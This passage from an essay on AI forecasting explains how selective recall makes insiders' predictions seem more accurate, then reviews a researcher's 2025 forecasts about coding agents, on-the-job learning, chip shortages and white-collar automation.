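People are more likely to repeat a prediction that came true, which makes insiders look more accurate than they are. Suppose researchers make 100 predictions and 30 come true. If listeners remember 80% of the successes and 10% of the failures, they remember 24 successes and 7 failures. The researchers then seem right 77% of the time instead of 30%.

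Dramatic mistakes can also be memorable. People quote Karpathy's "decade" prediction because he seemed to change his mind so quickly. Vague and mildly wrong predictions are the most likely to be forgotten.

In May 2025 Douglas also expected much more conclusive evidence by the end of the year that agents could do real software work, and he was just about right, judging by the enthusiasm for Claude that December. He thought models would start to learn on the job within a year or two, so by May 2027 at the latest. He thought the world would very likely be badly short of chips for running AI in 2027 and 2028. The price of renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026. He agreed with Bricken that AI would automate white-collar work within five years, even if algorithms stopped improving.

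Most of these claims are still unresolved, and some matter much more than the one about junior engineers. Douglas's coding forecast alone is not a representative test of his predictions, because it covered the subject he knew best, over the shortest period, in the field where his employer was trying hardest to make the forecast come true.
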